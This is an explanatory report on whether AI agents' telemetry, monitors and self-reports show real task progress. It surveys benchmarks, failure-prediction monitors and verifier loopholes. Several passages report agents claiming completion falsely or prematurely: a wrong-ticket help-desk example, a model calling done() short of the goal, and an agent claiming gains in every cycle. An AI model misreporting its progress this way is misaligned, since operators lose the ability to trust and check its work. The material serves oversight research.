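# Can operational telemetry tell whether an AI agent is making real progress on its task?

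## What do an agent's operational records contain, and what is progress?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Some agents work for hours on a single task, and their operators rarely watch every step. Instead, the operators have operational telemetry, the records that the running system emits of its model calls, tool calls, timings, costs, errors and token counts (tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write). Engineers designed such records to show how a system is running, for instance whether it is up, where it spends time and what it costs. It is less clear whether the same records can show that an agent is getting closer to finishing its task.

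### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into action. It assembles the context (the instructions, the task and everything that has happened so far in the run) and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message or a request to use a tool. If the output contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop ends when the model's output contains no tool request, or when the harness halts the run because it has reached its limit on time, money or steps.

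An agent interacts with anything outside the conversation only through tool calls. Some tools only read data, while others have side effects, which are changes that persist after the call, such as a new database row or a sent email. The user usually wants these side effects, so whether the task succeeds depends on what the tools changed in outside systems. But a run normally ends simply because the model stops calling tools, and that event looks the same whether or not the work is complete.

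### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common formats for telemetry. In its vocabulary, a log is a timestamped message, a metric is a number tracked over time, and a trace is the ordered record of one run. A trace is made up of spans, each covering one operation and recording its start, end, status and named attributes. Spans nest, so the span for a whole run contains the spans for its parts.

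The project's semantic conventions standardize names so that software from different vendors can read each other's records. Three types of span correspond closely to the agent's loop. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `invoke_agent`, which covers one invocation of an agent from start to finish. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each model call and another, `execute_tool`, for each tool run. A model-call span must record the operation and the provider. It should also record the model's name, the input and output token counts, and the finish reason (why the model stopped generating). A tool span should record the tool's name and, if available, an identifier for the call.

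All three spans share an error field, `error.type`, with values such as `timeout` or `500`. OpenTelemetry requires the field only if the operation ended in an error, so an error-free span doesn't have it. But a missing field is weak evidence that the call did what the agent needed, because a tool can return "no such customer" as an ordinary result, which the harness doesn't treat as an error.

Under the conventions, instrumentation should not capture the model's instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because these are often large and may contain private data. A tool call's arguments and result are also opt-in. A trace with default settings can therefore show that a tool called `update_ticket` ran without showing which ticket it updated or what the update was.

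The scheme has one place to record a judgement of quality, the evaluation event, which was added in version 1.38 according to a database company's history of the conventions (Greptime, 2026). Whoever evaluates an agent's output, whether with a test script, a human reviewer or a second model, can record the verdict there. The event standardises the verdict's form, but the verdict's accuracy depends entirely on the evaluator. Evaluation events are optional, so a trace without one is valid.

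Published accounts disagree about whether these conventions are stable. In April 2026 both span pages were labeled Development and referred to a future stable version, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* had the same label in May. The project has since moved the conventions to their own repository. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice now at the old address, does not mention a stable release, and TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, reports that the new repository still labels them Development. Business Tech Navigator, a technology news site, reports instead that the working group has released a stable specification. OpenTelemetry's own pages do not support that report, so it is safer to treat the conventions as still in Development.

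The label has practical consequences. Greptime notes that version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, while OpenTelemetry told existing instrumentation to keep emitting the old version by default. Two agents can therefore record the same fact under different names, and a dashboard that queries only one name will miss data recorded under the other.

### The counters of a coding agent

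Coding agents can emit records that sit closer to the work. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the telemetry documentation for the company's coding agent Claude Code, lists eight metrics: sessions started, lines of code modified, pull requests created, commits created, cost in dollars, tokens used, permission decisions on code edits, and active time. (A commit is a saved set of changes. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project's main code.)

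Each of these counters records an event when it happens. Claude Code raises the line counter both when it adds code and when it removes code, so an agent that writes a hundred lines and then deletes them adds two hundred to the count and leaves the program unchanged. The pull request counter rises when the agent opens a pull request and does not fall if reviewers later reject it. The list has no counter for passing tests or merged pull requests.

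Claude Code can also export traces, a beta feature that is off by default. Each user prompt has a root span, with the model requests and tool calls beneath it. Only three types of span can end with the status `ERROR`: model requests, the execution step inside a tool call, and hooks, which are commands that the operator attaches to events in the run. The root span always ends as `UNSET`, whatever happened inside it, so an operator who searches for failed runs by root span status will find none. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, advises developers to pass a failed tool call's error status up to the parent span. This makes errors more visible, but it doesn't help detect the many failures that involve no error.

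### An error-free trace of an unfinished task

Consider an invented help-desk agent. The staff of a clinic cannot open their patient records, and a manager tells the agent to raise the clinic's records ticket from low priority to urgent. The agent searches the ticket system, updates a ticket and replies that the priority is now urgent. With default settings the trace looks like this:

| Span | Duration | Tokens in / out | Other attributes | `error.type` |
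|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | 7.9 s | 6,600 / 225 | agent name | absent |
| model call | 2.1 s | 1,850 / 60 | finish reason: tool request | absent |
| `execute_tool search_tickets` | 0.4 s | – | call identifier | absent |
| model call | 2.6 s | 2,300 / 75 | finish reason: tool request | absent |
| `execute_tool update_ticket` | 0.6 s | – | call identifier | absent |
| model call | 1.9 s | 2,450 / 90 | finish reason: stop | absent |

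The clinic has two open tickets, one about the records and an older one about a printer, and the agent updated the printer ticket. The records ticket is still at low priority, so the task is not done, although none of the spans shows an error.

Each field is accurate on its own. The fifth span's name and duration show that the harness ran `update_ticket` and waited 0.6 seconds for it, and the missing `error.type` shows that the tool returned without reporting a failure. None of these fields identifies the ticket or its priority. The finish reason on the last model call shows that the model ended its reply itself rather than hitting a length limit, but not whether the task required more. The token counts show how many tokens the run used, and the clean root span shows that the harness reached the end of the loop.

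At least three situations would produce this same trace. The agent may have updated the right ticket, it may have updated the wrong one, or it may have picked the right ticket but the ticket service queued the request for approval and later dropped it. If the operator opts in to recording tool arguments, the ticket number appears in the trace, and anyone who knows which ticket the manager meant can tell the first two situations apart. The third still looks like the first, because in both the arguments are correct and the service replied "request accepted". *LiveUIBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate application workflows, uses a priority change to make the same point, that an acknowledgment by itself establishes only that the interface responded. Someone has to read the ticket to confirm the change. The agent's closing message cannot confirm it, because in the second and third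 situations that message is a false success, a claim of completion that the actual state contradicts. By default, the trace does not contain the message either.

### Two ways to measure progress

Once someone has set an acceptance condition, the test that finished work must meet, a task is either done or not. For the help-desk task, the condition might be that the records ticket is marked urgent and no other ticket has changed. Progress is less obvious because it concerns a run that has not yet met the condition. A workable definition of progress is a change in the state of the world, or in usable knowledge, that makes meeting the condition more likely.

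The simplest way to put a number on this is to list milestones, intermediate conditions that someone can check separately, and to count:

milestone fraction = milestones met / all milestones

*ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark for tool-using models, uses such lists. For each scenario, an annotator writes the starting state, the milestones, and "minefields", which are events that must not occur. The fraction of milestones met is easy to read and audit. But it gives every milestone the same weight, so an agent that has met four out of five may have done the four trivial ones. Someone must also know the route to the goal in advance, and nobody may know it for an open-ended repair or a research problem.

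The alternative is to measure the chance of success directly. Let *s* be the full state of the run, which includes both the outside systems and whatever the agent has learned, and let *b* be a budget of time, money or steps. Then

V(s) = the probability that the agent will meet the acceptance condition from state *s* with budget *b* remaining

and the progress between an earlier state *s* and a later state *s′* is V(s′) − V(s), with the same *b* in both terms. Holding the budget fixed matters. An hour of work also uses up an hour, and if *b* shrank as the clock ran, a run could make real headway and still show a falling V because its deadline was closer. Both quantities are of interest to an operator, but only the first is progress.

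V cannot be measured directly. In principle, one can estimate it by saving the state, restarting the agent from it many times with the same budget, and counting how often it succeeds. Suppose 5 of 20 restarts succeed from an earlier state and 8 of 20 from a later one. The estimates are 0.25 and 0.40, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.15, as large as the apparent gain, so twenty restarts from each state are too few to distinguish this gain from luck. Many tasks don't allow restarts at all, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

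The two measures can disagree, for example in debugging. Suppose a web service has failed and there are three possible causes. The second is the real one, but the agent does not know this. Its budget allows one repair attempt, which always works if it targets the real cause, and the agent picks at random among the causes it has not yet excluded. V starts at 1/3. The agent then reads a log file and rules out the first cause, so V rises to 1/2. The service is still down, and the agent has still completed none of the three milestones on a list such as "fault repaired, test added, fix deployed". The trace records the discovery as one more successful file read, identical in form to a read from which the agent learned nothing.

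The milestone fraction can also rise while the chance of finishing the task falls. Suppose an agent has €900 to book a flight and a hotel. It buys a non-refundable flight for €700, then finds that the cheapest hotel costs €250. Its milestone fraction has risen from zero to one half, but it can no longer meet the acceptance condition. Milestones are a fair proxy for progress only when each one is necessary and none uses up what the next one needs.

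### Three kinds of claim

Statements about an agent's work fall into three kinds, and each needs its own evidence.

Some claims about an agent's progress are about what it did, for example that it called `update_ticket`, ran for four hours or opened a pull request. Telemetry is good evidence for these if the instrumentation covers the action. Other claims are about the state of the world, for example that the records ticket is set to urgent or that the program passes its tests. The evidence for these comes from checking the system concerned. A trace supports them only if we assume that the tool did what its reply implied, and in the help-desk case that assumption could fail. The remaining claims are about whether the result is worth having. The ticket may be set to urgent when the clinic needed a telephone call, and a pull request may pass every test but add a feature that nobody wants. A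 database query can't settle whether a result is worth having, because that depends on what people needed.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the first of these boundaries by modeling a customer-service conversation as a state with two components. The world component holds the databases, such as customer records and the settings of a simulated phone. The history component logs every action, observation and message. A trace is a partial copy of the history, so the question about telemetry is how much one can infer about the world from the history alone.

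### How τ²-bench and AppWorld score a run

Both of these benchmarks grade agents mainly on the state of their environment. The method goes back to *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which compared the database at the end of a conversation with an annotated goal state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on the design of agent benchmarks, calls this final-state evaluation. By its definition, an agent has solved the task if the run ends in a state equivalent to the one that a reference sequence of tool calls would have produced, regardless of the steps the agent took.

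The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, keeps the original's database comparison and its test of whether the agent communicated the required information. It adds three more checks, and each task can use a subset of the five. Status assertions test particular conditions in the final world state. The other two use the history, testing whether the conversation satisfies a plain-language description (such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue") and whether every action in the reference solution occurs somewhere in the run.

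In the telecom tasks, where the simulated user also has tools, Barres and colleagues judge success by assertions alone. In one building block, an initialisation function switches the user's phone to airplane mode, the solution is to turn airplane mode off, and an assertion function tests whether the phone's service status is "connected". The agent gets no credit for explaining airplane mode well if the phone stays offline. Barres and colleagues combine such blocks into longer tasks and use a program to check that each task's reference solution makes every assertion true and that the problem persists until the solution's last step is done.

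AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. Its scoring compares the applications' databases before and after the run (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026, *AppWorld-UL*). Unit tests, which are small programs that each check one condition, verify that all the expected changes happened and no unexpected ones did, while allowing for more than one valid route. Task goal completion is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passed every test. Scenario goal completion is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent solved every variant, where a scenario is a template that generates several variants of a task. *AppWorld-UL* reports 85.3% task goal completion and 70.6% scenario goal completion for an agent built on GPT-5.5 on the original AppWorld tasks, so in a fair share of scenarios the agent solved some variants but not others.

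Final-state scoring closes the gap that the help-desk trace left open, but it has two limits as a measure of progress. First, the score is all or nothing, so an agent that stopped one step short gets the same zero as one that never started. Second, the score is reliable only if the tests catch errors. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) planted errors in correct runs and graded the results. AppWorld's tests rejected every run with missing or wrong work, but in two of the sixteen task templates examined, they passed a run that made a requested change twice. Abrich devised the errors after reading the tests' source code, so the audit shows that such gaps exist but does not estimate how often agents make errors that the tests miss.

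### Measuring the error of a check

A check's false-accept rate is the share of bad work it passes, and its false-reject rate is the share of good work it fails. For example, a duplicated payment request that gets through AppWorld's tests is a false accept. Many detectors instead give each run a suspicion score, and the operator chooses a threshold to turn the scores into verdicts. For these detectors, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that the detector scores a random failing run as more suspicious than a random successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

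Suppose a detector scores five runs:

| Run | Actual outcome | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.9 |
| B | succeeded | 0.6 |
| C | failed | 0.4 |
| D | succeeded | 0.3 |
| E | succeeded | 0.1 |

There are six ways to pair a failing run with a successful one. Failing run A outscores all three successful runs, B, D and E, while failing run C outscores D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are therefore ordered correctly, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. If the operator rejects every run scoring above 0.5, the check accepts one of the two failing runs (C) and rejects one of the three successful ones (B), so the false-accept rate is 1/2 and the false-reject rate is 1/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also catches C, which reduces the false-accept rate to zero and leaves the false-reject rate unchanged. The AUROC stays at 0.83 because it depends only on how the runs are ranked,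 not on the threshold. A check can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still have a poor false-accept rate at the threshold in use.

The chance that an accepted run is bad depends partly on how many runs are good to begin with, so the false-accept rate alone doesn't give it. If a check wrongly accepts 10% of bad runs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, about 1% of the runs it passes are bad when 90% of all runs are good, and about 31% are bad when only 20% are good.

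## Can activity patterns show that a run is stuck or failing?

The help-desk example showed that a failed task can produce a trace without errors, but that trace had only six spans. A long run can have hundreds, and the pattern across them can contain information that no single span does. For example, an agent that has sent the same failing command thirty times is probably not about to finish. The strongest argument for telemetry is that such patterns predict the outcome early enough for the operator to stop a bad run and save much of its cost.

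### Rules for loops and stalls

The simplest detectors are fixed rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a hard limit on steps, a limit on repeating a tool call with the same arguments, and an alarm if the agent's state has not changed for some number of steps. For a coding agent, "no change" could mean it hasn't edited any files or opened any new ones. Operators can also cap the cost of a run.

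A step limit is slow to catch a stuck agent. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that agents repeatedly tried to read a file that did not exist, and that the harness's existing limits were too coarse to catch this. The harness now reduces each call's tool name and arguments to a short fingerprint and compares it with those of the last 20 calls, which catches a loop within three repetitions. *DeLoop* (2026) also compares the tool's reply. It counts a step as a repeat only if the same call has already returned the same observation, which means the agent learned nothing new. The stuck detector in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, fires after four identical pairs of action and result, or three if the result is an error. It also detects agents that alternate between the same two steps.

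Such rules add almost no overhead, and they often work. In *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for analysing genetic sequencing data, the harness responds to a repeated call by telling the model to summarise its result. This happened 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. Besides wasting money, loops can repeat side effects, which *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists among their consequences.

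The rules also raise false alarms. Suppose an agent starts a software build that takes twenty minutes and asks for its status once a minute. Until the build finishes, every call has the same arguments and the same reply, "building". Each of the repeat rules above would fire within five minutes, although the build is advancing and the agent is right to wait. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, lets developers override its loop detector for tools that repeat harmlessly, but developers need to know in advance which tools those are.

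Activity rules can also miss a run that is stuck. An agent that has blamed the wrong function for a bug might rewrite it, run the tests, see the same failure and try another rewrite, forty times. Each edit is different, so no edit call repeats, and the files keep changing, so the stall rule doesn't trigger either. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) stops a run after eight identical failing calls, but a single call with different arguments ends the streak. A cost limit would eventually stop the rewrites, but it would also stop an expensive run that was one edit away from success.

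### How FailFast predicts failure

Researchers have therefore trained models on past runs instead of writing rules by hand. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such monitor, FailFast, for coding agents. An agent built on the model Qwen3.6-27B made 11 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An attempt counted as a success if its fix passed the project's tests. The researchers set aside 100 of the issues for testing the monitor.

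They then cut the runs into prefixes. A prefix is the part of a run up to some step, which is all the information available to a monitor at that moment. From each prefix, FailFast receives the text of the issue, the last eight steps (the agent's reasoning, actions and results) and the latest step that changed the code. The monitor is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters that learns to predict from this input whether the run will succeed.

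A single label for a run of up to 100 steps gives the monitor little to learn from, so Wang and colleagues added two more training signals. They replayed the agents' commands, ran the tests on the unfinished code, and trained the monitor to estimate how many of the failing tests the agent had already fixed. They also paired prefixes from a successful and a failed run of the same issue, taken at a similar stage, and trained the monitor to rate the successful one higher. Because both runs concern the same issue, the monitor cannot tell them apart by recognising hard issues.

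At each step of a new run, FailFast combines its estimates into a failure score:

p_fail = σ(w · [v, g, φ] + b)

Here *v* is the predicted chance of success, *g* is the estimated share of failing tests now fixed, and φ measures how far the run has advanced in steps. The weights *w* and *b* come from past runs, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. FailFast ignores the first 20 steps, which are noisy. After that, each high score counts as a vote, and FailFast stops the run when there are enough votes, either in total or in a row.

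Someone still has to choose the score at which to stop a run. Wang and colleagues set a limit on the share of successful runs that could be stopped by mistake, then chose the setting that caught the most failing runs within that limit. They call this share the false-positive rate, which is the same as the false-reject rate because stopping a run means rejecting it. For comparison, they built a second monitor that used only the step count.

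| Target false-reject rate | Monitor | Failing runs caught | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | FailFast | 30.5% | 20.4% |
| 5% | step count only | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| 25% | FailFast | 68.3% | 49.0% |
| 25% | step count only | 50.9% | 33.7% |

The 5% setting stopped 67 of 500 test runs. Of these, 51 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Another 116 failing runs continued to the end. The step counter saved more than half as many tokens as FailFast, using only a step count, which is available in any trace. FailFast requires the text of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, which telemetry omits by default.

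A run may have made progress even when the alarm is correct. In the second half of the system, RestartSmart, the agent starts again from scratch but can view and apply the stopped run's code edits. At the 25% setting, this raised the share of issues resolved from 66.6% to 71.8% and used 43.8% more tokens. Restarting without the old edits reached only 66.8%, so some of the runs that FailFast stopped had evidently produced useful work.

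### StopLoss and EarlyEval

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave their monitor only the step number and the last three actions with their results. They labelled every such window from a failed run "abort" and nearly every window from a successful run "continue", then fine-tuned language models of about 7 billion parameters on windows from 4,867 tasks. StopLoss averages five of these models. It checks a run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and uses the probability of the answer "abort" as the failure score. Liang and colleagues used the highest score from each of 90 successful runs to set a threshold that would have stopped at most 5% of them. Because the labels come from the final outcome, an expensive run that eventually passes counts as a success, even if a spending cap might have stopped it.

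They measured the result as cost per retained solve, meaning total spending divided by the number of tasks that the agent still solves. Relative to letting every run finish, it changes by the factor

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

where *g* is now the share of running costs that stopping avoids, *m* is the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and *r* is the false-reject rate. Stopping saves money only if *g* is larger than *m* + *r*. On 425 SWE-bench Verified runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss stopped 6 of 119 failing runs and 3 of 306 successful ones, and lowered the cost per retained solve by 4.5%. That is a modest gain from a cautious monitor. FailFast's 5% setting gives about 0.80/0.95 in the same formula, or 16% fewer tokens per solved issue, though the agents and the units of cost differ.

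In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to make benchmarks cheaper by predicting a run's score and skipping the rest of the run. They trained two sets of decision trees on labelled prefixes of runs, one to recognise coming success and one to recognise coming failure, and a run stops when either set is confident enough. The inputs include many things an operator could compute from telemetry, such as the number of edits and test runs, the steps since the last edit, repeated actions, and whether the count of failing tests is falling.

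On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 35% of runs early, correctly predicted 95% of their outcomes and saved 26% of all steps. Across three benchmarks, it saved 13–26% of steps with 89–97% accuracy. When Shi and colleagues removed the behavioural inputs, the saving on SWE-bench Verified fell from 26.0% to 16.4%, but removing the text inputs barely changed it (26.5%). This is some of the best evidence that activity patterns, as distinct from what the agent writes, can predict a run's outcome.

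### A monitor that only recognises hard tasks

A monitor can also get results like these by predicting failure from the difficulty of the task, without detecting anything about how the current run is going. Shi and colleagues tested each agent on tasks that the agents in the training data had also attempted, so EarlyEval could learn which tasks usually fail.

Suppose that an agent attempts an easy task 100 times and succeeds 90 times, then attempts a hard task 100 times and succeeds 10 times. A monitor gives every run of the easy task a suspicion score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9. It never looks at what the agent does. With one point for each correctly ordered pair and half a point for each tie, its AUROC works out as follows:

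| Failing run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard task | easy task | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 8,100 |
| hard task | hard task | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| easy task | easy task | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| easy task | hard task | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 |

The total is 9,000 points from 10,000 pairs, an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50, so this monitor can't help an operator tell whether the current run is going wrong.

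The example enlarges one by Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, who split the overall figure into its two parts:

A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

A_within is the AUROC over pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, A_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs, and *w* is the share of pairs in the first group. In the example, *w* is 0.18. It shrinks quickly as a benchmark adds tasks, and it was at most 0.00068 in the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. At that weight, a monitor that went from guessing to perfectly ranking runs within every task would raise its overall AUROC by about 0.0003 if nothing else changed. The overall AUROC therefore barely reflects how well a monitor can tell failing runs from successful ones on the same task, which a live monitor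 needs to do.

A task's difficulty is the same at step 200 as at step 1, so a score that reflects only difficulty cannot show whether the agent has moved closer to finishing.

### What remains within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked for the remaining signal in several large collections of repeated attempts. In 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models, a predictor based only on each model's failure rate on each task had an overall AUROC of 0.945. A predictor based on a run's first five turns had an AUROC of 0.686 overall, but 0.543 when comparing attempts at the same task. In 67,074 runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from turn 2 to turn 20.

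EarlyEval did no better on the same Qwen runs. Its overall AUROC was already 0.72 before the agent had taken any action, when task difficulty was the only basis for prediction. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps and still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Continue or Restart?*. They replayed recorded runs and compared restarts guided by a failure score with the same number of random restarts. The guided restarts did better, but almost entirely because they rarely stopped runs on easy issues. Choosing which attempt at a given issue to stop changed the result by between −0.11 and +0.24 percentage points.

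FailFast and StopLoss do save tokens, but abandoning hard tasks early would save tokens too, so the savings don't establish that either monitor can tell a bad run from a good run of the same task. StopLoss's test data had only one run per task for each model, so they don't allow that comparison. Wang and colleagues did train on pairs of runs on the same issue, but they report catches and savings for all issues combined. They also tested a version of FailFast that received the issue text without the recent steps. At a 15% false-reject rate, it caught 44.9% of failing runs, compared with 58.1% for the full monitor. Recent activity therefore improves detection, but the monitor can catch most of that number of failing runs without it.

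The within-task signal gets stronger as a run goes on. For the Llama models, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, counting only runs that lasted at least ten turns. This is consistent with the fact that FailFast gave no warnings over the first 20 steps. The signal is also stronger for weaker models. Across 17 models on a benchmark covering ten domains, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this as a correlation, since the models differ in more than ability. If the pattern holds, this kind of monitoring will get harder as agents improve.

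Successful and failed runs of the same task leave different traces. The best evidence comes from *Divergent Paths*, in which Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) ran three models 50 times on each task and kept the tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed. They converted every action and observation into a vector that represents its meaning. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on about 33 labelled runs and used it to predict the outcomes of the rest. The within-task AUROC reached 0.95, and the best classifier scored at least 0.77 in every combination of model and benchmark.

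However, the classifiers were tested under favourable conditions. They saw complete runs, which in customer-service tasks include the database changes that determine the outcome. They also had dozens of graded attempts at the same task, which an operator with a new task does not have. For runs still in progress, Gill and colleagues needed only a few labelled attempts per task, but their results were weaker. On τ²-bench, their predictor stopped 45% of runs early at a confidence threshold of 0.9, and its predictions were correct for 84% of those runs. On a medical benchmark, it performed close to chance.

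Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of known quality under a fixed token budget, where tokens saved on one run could be used to attempt other tasks. If the operator already chose tasks by their likely difficulty, early stopping began to help only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they measured had 0.50 to 0.55. Knowledge of difficulty was far more useful for deciding what to attempt. With 2 million tokens and another Qwen model, using it to choose tasks raised the number solved to 162, from 53 when tasks were taken in turn.

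Even an evident mistake in a trace often doesn't mark a drop in the agent's chance of success. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used restarts to estimate the chance of success at each step of coding agents' failed runs. They also had four language models mark where each run went wrong. For 66% of the marks, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step. Either the agent could still recover, or its chances had already fallen.

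### When the model or the task changes

All of these predictors learn from verified outcomes. Hidden tests labelled the runs for FailFast and StopLoss, and benchmark scores labelled them for EarlyEval. The predictors rely on these labels to link telemetry patterns to success or failure, so a predictor trained on the results of a faulty test will learn the fault too. The predictors will also learn how particular agents behave on particular tasks, and that behaviour can change.

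Switching to a new model is the mildest change. Without retraining, FailFast saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens for four different models at the 5% setting, but all on the same benchmark and harness. StopLoss was trained on GPT runs and ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs less well. It stopped none of them at its chosen threshold on SWE-bench Verified.

A new harness hurts prediction more than a new model does, probably because the harness shapes the pattern of calls and replies. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, EarlyEval saved 25.4% of steps with a model it hadn't seen before and 17.7% with a new harness. New kinds of task hurt prediction even more. Gill and colleagues found that their trained predictor did no better than an untrained one on an unseen benchmark.

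A monitor can also wrongly stop far more runs on harder tasks, even when it ranks runs about as well as before. For GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss had nearly the same AUROC on SWE-bench Verified (0.622) as on tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro (0.614), and Liang and colleagues kept the same threshold. But the false-reject rate rose from 1.0% to 27.8%, with StopLoss stopping 40 of the 144 Pro runs that would have succeeded. One likely reason is that successful runs on Pro are longer and face more checks, each of which can raise a false alarm. The cost per retained solve still fell by 24.2%, so an operator who watched only that figure would have seen an improvement.

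Liang and colleagues could count the 40 lost successes because they were replaying runs that had already finished. In live use, stopping a run hides whether it would have succeeded, so the operator cannot tell whether the alarm was correct. To measure the false-reject rate after a change of model or task, the operator has to let some flagged runs continue and then verify what they produced.

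## Can the agent's own progress reports be trusted?

An operator can read the agent's own progress reports instead of inferring progress from its activity. The agent has the task, its tool calls and their results in its context, so it has more information than most of the monitors described above. But its reports are useful only if they match what happened. A wrong report can do damage even if no person reads it, because the harness often acts on the model's output.

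### How a model's signal ends a run

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines how 17 agent frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses for developers, decide whether a run continues. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model generates. Most often, the run ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Other frameworks wait for the model to call a special tool such as `final_answer`, or search its text for a phrase such as `CAMEL_TASK_DONE`. Three frameworks use program logic or a fixed limit, and the documentation for the remaining one does not explain how a normal run ends. Wang and colleagues chose well-known frameworks rather than a random sample, so their count shows only that relying on model output is common.

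Agent software can also enter the model's signal in the operator's records as fact. OpenHands sets a run's status to `FINISHED`, which its code defines as "completed the current task", when the model replies with text and no tool call. A run in which the model only paused to comment on its work therefore gets the same status as one that met its goal.

τ²-bench has a mode without a simulated customer, in which the model ends the run by calling `done()`. In one such run, the task required a phone connection of at least 200 Mbps, and the model called `done()` at 27.5 Mbps. Over 114 telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 ended 63 runs with a score of zero and GPT-5.5 ended 30 that way. Some of these may be cases where the model gave up rather than false successes, but the harness stopped either way.

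### Stage reports on τ²-bench

To test reports throughout a run, Wang and colleagues added one instruction to τ²-bench. The agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag for the stage the task had reached:

| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `NEEDS_INFO` | the agent is still gathering information |
| `READY` | the agent is about to act and nothing has changed yet |
| `POST_OBS` | something has changed, but the task is not done |
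| `COMPLETED` | nothing remains to be done |

They derived the correct tag from the state of the environment. For each message, a program replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and inspected the result before anyone looked at the agent's tag. The correct tag was `COMPLETED` if the benchmark's assertions held and, on 20 tasks, if the agent had also transferred the customer to a human. Before the first change to the environment, either of the first two tags counted as correct, because the environment looks the same whether the agent is gathering information or ready to act.

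Eleven models ran all the telecom tasks. Four of them usually left the tag out, and the other seven included it in at least 93% of messages. Four generations of OpenAI models were wrong at different stages:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
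| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 reported their progress reliably at the start and end of a task but were almost always wrong in between, which is when an operator most needs a progress report. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage the task had already passed. For example, an agent that had changed a customer's settings would still report that it was about to act. The remaining 10–18% claimed completion too early, which is more dangerous if the harness stops when the agent reports completion.

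The newest models have the opposite weakness: they often fail to report that a task is done. GPT-6 Astra made no mid-task errors, but it tagged fewer than half of its messages as `COMPLETED` after the task was done. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were also more accurate mid-task (74.1% and 94.7%) than after completion (63.8% and 63.6%). All of their wrong tags after completion were for an earlier stage. These models may be waiting for the customer to confirm the fix. Outside the transfer tasks, GPT-6 Astra sent 42 messages after completion but before the customer had written anything like "it works now", and it tagged none of them `COMPLETED`. Waiting may be sensible, since the customer has the phone and can check whether it works. But Wang and colleagues detected confirmations with keywords and don't claim to have found the cause.

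GPT-6 Astra's scores also depend on how the harness parses its replies. The model wrapped every reply in JSON, a structured data format, and the original parser rejected all of its tags. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from a second reading that removed the wrapper. A harness using the original parser would have received no usable reports from GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model mid-task.

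Accurate reports also occurred without successful work, and vice versa. In one run, GPT-5.5 completed the task even though both of its mid-task tags were `READY`. In other runs, agents reported completion on unfinished tasks. Wang and colleagues also cite a pilot study by Park and Choi (2026), in which an agent running in a long loop claimed an improvement in every cycle, although most cycles produced no measured gain.

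### StageIF and the choice of stop rule

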